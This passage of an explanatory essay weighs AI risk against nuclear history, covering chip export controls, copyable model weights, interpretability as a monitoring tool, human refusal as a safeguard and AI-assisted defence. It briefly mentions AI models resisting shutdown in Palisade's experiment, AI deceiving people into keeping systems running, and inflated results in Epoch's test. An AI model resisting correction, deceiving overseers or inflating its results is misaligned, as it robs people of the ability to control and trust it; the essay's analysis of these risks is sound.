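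Optimists can reasonably point out that weapons have always had a thinking enemy behind them, and that people have coped with clever opponents for as long as there have been wars. But those human opponents needed sleep, took years to train and could not be copied, and most of them had cities and families that the other side could threaten. AI also differs from earlier weapons in a way that supports optimism, because developers can try to train a model to pursue good goals, which nobody could do with a bomb. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can check that the training has worked.

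### Points of control

Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Making that much requires a large plant. Inspectors can weigh the material and detect its radiation, and a thief who steals some can't copy it to get more.

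AI has no perfect equivalent. The table compares the things that governments might try to control.

| What to control | What it takes to produce | How easily it spreads | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium for bombs | Enrichment plants or reactors | Heavy, and impossible to copy | Weight and radiation |
| Advanced AI chips | Factories that only a few companies can run | Smugglers can move them, but hardly anyone can copy them | Location and electricity use |
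| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Months of training in a large data centre | Anyone with a copy can make more | Almost nothing once they are public |
| Training methods and other software | Research | Through papers, staff and spies | Very little |

Chips are the best of these options for AI. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviewed, argue that governments can control chips in a way they can't control data or software, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Mauricio Baker thinks inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones if they focused on chips and developed the techniques early. Other proposals rely on the same idea. *Chips for Peace* proposes sharing the benefits of AI with countries that accept safety rules and keeping chips from those that don't. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues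 expect governments to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres.

Chips are harder to track than uranium, though, because they give off no radiation. Bloomberg found that at least two Chinese data centres were running some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, which the United States had not approved for export to China. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists the report along with Nvidia's decision to stop shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The United States had tightened its rules because Chinese companies could use chips in other countries. These controls have clearly made chips harder for China to get, but some restricted chips have still reached it.

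The bigger weakness of controlling chips is that a model is easy to copy once it has been trained. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an inexpensive drive. Sastry and colleagues point out that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A country that enriches uranium cannot send copies of it to others over the internet. Some companies publish their weights on purpose. In cybersecurity, the best of these open models now perform about as well as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Controlling chips may therefore keep most groups from being first to a dangerous ability, but this evidence suggests that others will have it about half a year later unless the leading developers and governments also control the weights.

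Hatz lists some political differences as well. A government built the first atomic bomb, while private companies are building the most advanced AI. After Hiroshima nobody doubted what the weapon could do, but experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Hatz also notes that AI may change so fast that the most relevant nuclear comparison is out of date before researchers finish studying it.

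Inspectors could at least measure what was inside a nuclear missile. The closest equivalent for AI is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the largest in the field, announced that it would shift to safety work that can produce results within eighteen months. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

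This is progress, since nobody could do anything similar a few years ago. But a developer who wants to know whether a model has safe aims still has to rely mainly on watching how it behaves.

### People who can refuse

Generals and dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. In the spring of 1917, after a failed offensive, soldiers in about half of the French army's divisions refused to attack again, though most agreed to hold their trenches. The army executed several dozen of them, but it also gave the men more leave and paused its large offensives. In October 1918, German sailors refused to take the fleet out for a last hopeless battle. Their mutiny spread, and within two weeks the Kaiser had lost his throne. Vasily Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov were also in a position to refuse, or at least to hesitate.

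Workers have had similar power. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its height. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took over the work.

AI may remove much of the protection that comes from needing people's cooperation. Each drone in Ukraine still needs a pilot for most of its flight, but an army of autonomous drones would need far fewer people, and none of them would have to watch the victims die. The same problem applies inside AI companies. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" have some influence because their employers can't do without them. Once a company has a superhuman AI researcher, which the AI Futures Project defines as one the company would prefer to any human team, its staff can still object, but a strike would no longer slow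 the work.

Human refusal was never a reliable safeguard. Aircrews burned Tokyo, most soldiers on both sides of the First World War obeyed orders to attack year after year, and people enforced most of history's tyrannies. Losing the possibility of refusal would still be serious, even though refusal did not usually prevent disasters.

AI also still depends heavily on people, who mine the metals, make the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres. Robots are nowhere near able to do all this, so a system that got rid of everyone next year would soon stop working. This is a strong argument against some scenarios of sudden extinction, but a weaker one against a loss of control, because people who don't know what an AI is doing, or who are paid or deceived, can still keep the power on.

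Developers could also train AI to refuse some orders, as a good soldier would. A model that obeys every order gives whoever controls it an army that never disobeys, while one that won't help plan a coup would replace some of the protection that human consciences have provided. Such training is worth doing, but it is in tension with keeping AI correctable, because a model that refuses whenever its own judgement differs might also refuse a shutdown or a change to its training. The most promising compromise is to train models to decline to take part in something terrible but never to resist when people correct them or turn them off. Palisade's experiment shows that even training models not to resist, the simpler part, needs more work.

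### AI as an aid to adaptation

AI can help develop countermeasures against the dangers it creates, whereas earlier weapons did little to help people adapt to them. This is the best reason to think AI might turn out better than the five conditions suggest.

The clearest examples come from computer security. In 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA ended a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final round the systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task. Much stronger models are available now. Good models could also search for signs of a new epidemic, test other models for dangerous behaviour, or help officials compare drafts of a treaty. Most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AI to make people better at solving problems and making difficult decisions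 over the next twenty years, though the public is more doubtful.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest mainly in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures to prevent a superintelligence from escaping would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience would keep most of its value even if AI turns out not to be one, since stronger software and better hospitals would still be useful. But it would help much less against a system that people could no longer stop.

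For AI to help defence more than it adds to the danger, defenders need to get the best systems first and use their lead. The half-year gap between closed and open models in cybersecurity gives companies time to let the owners of important software look for flaws before criminals have equally good tools. But thousands of organisations then have to install each repair. Some take years, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't done it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption applies here too, to the disadvantage of defenders. Hospitals will be slow to adopt AI protection for the same reasons they are slow to adopt other technology, including safety reviews that criminals don't face.

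A similar problem arises even if AI speeds up safety work just as much as it speeds up dangerous work. Suppose a danger would take T years to arrive at the old pace, and people would need P years to prepare for it. AI makes the dangerous work c times as fast and the preparation s times as fast. But h of the P years go on things that AI can't hurry, such as passing laws, building trust between governments or waiting to see whether a medicine has side effects. People are then ready in time only if:

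h + (P − h)/s ≤ T/c

In a hypothetical case, a danger is six years away and preparing for it takes five years, two of which can't be shortened. Without AI, people finish a year early. If AI triples the speed of both the dangerous work and the preparations, the danger arrives after two years, but the preparations take 2 + 3/3 = 3 years, so people finish a year late. If they limit the dangerous work to double speed and let the preparations run at triple speed where possible, both take three years and people finish just in time. More generally, whenever part of the preparation depends on human institutions, an equal speed-up shortens the preparations by a smaller proportion than it shortens the time until the danger arrives.

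Nobody knows the real values of c and s. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers AI development as a whole, and the same companies develop much of what makes models safer, such as better monitoring, using the same computers. A company could raise s by giving its safety researchers a larger share of its computing power, but competition pushes it to use that power for the next model instead.

Defenders also need to trust the AI they use. People can check a proposed software repair fairly easily by attacking the program again. It is much harder to check an AI's argument that its successor is safe, and this is the work that would matter most for preventing a loss of control. In Epoch's test, people caught the inflated results because they could rerun the experiments and compare them with a known answer. If AI systems produce safety research faster than people can check it, other AI systems will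 have to do some of the checking, and they may have the same faults if developers trained them in the same way.
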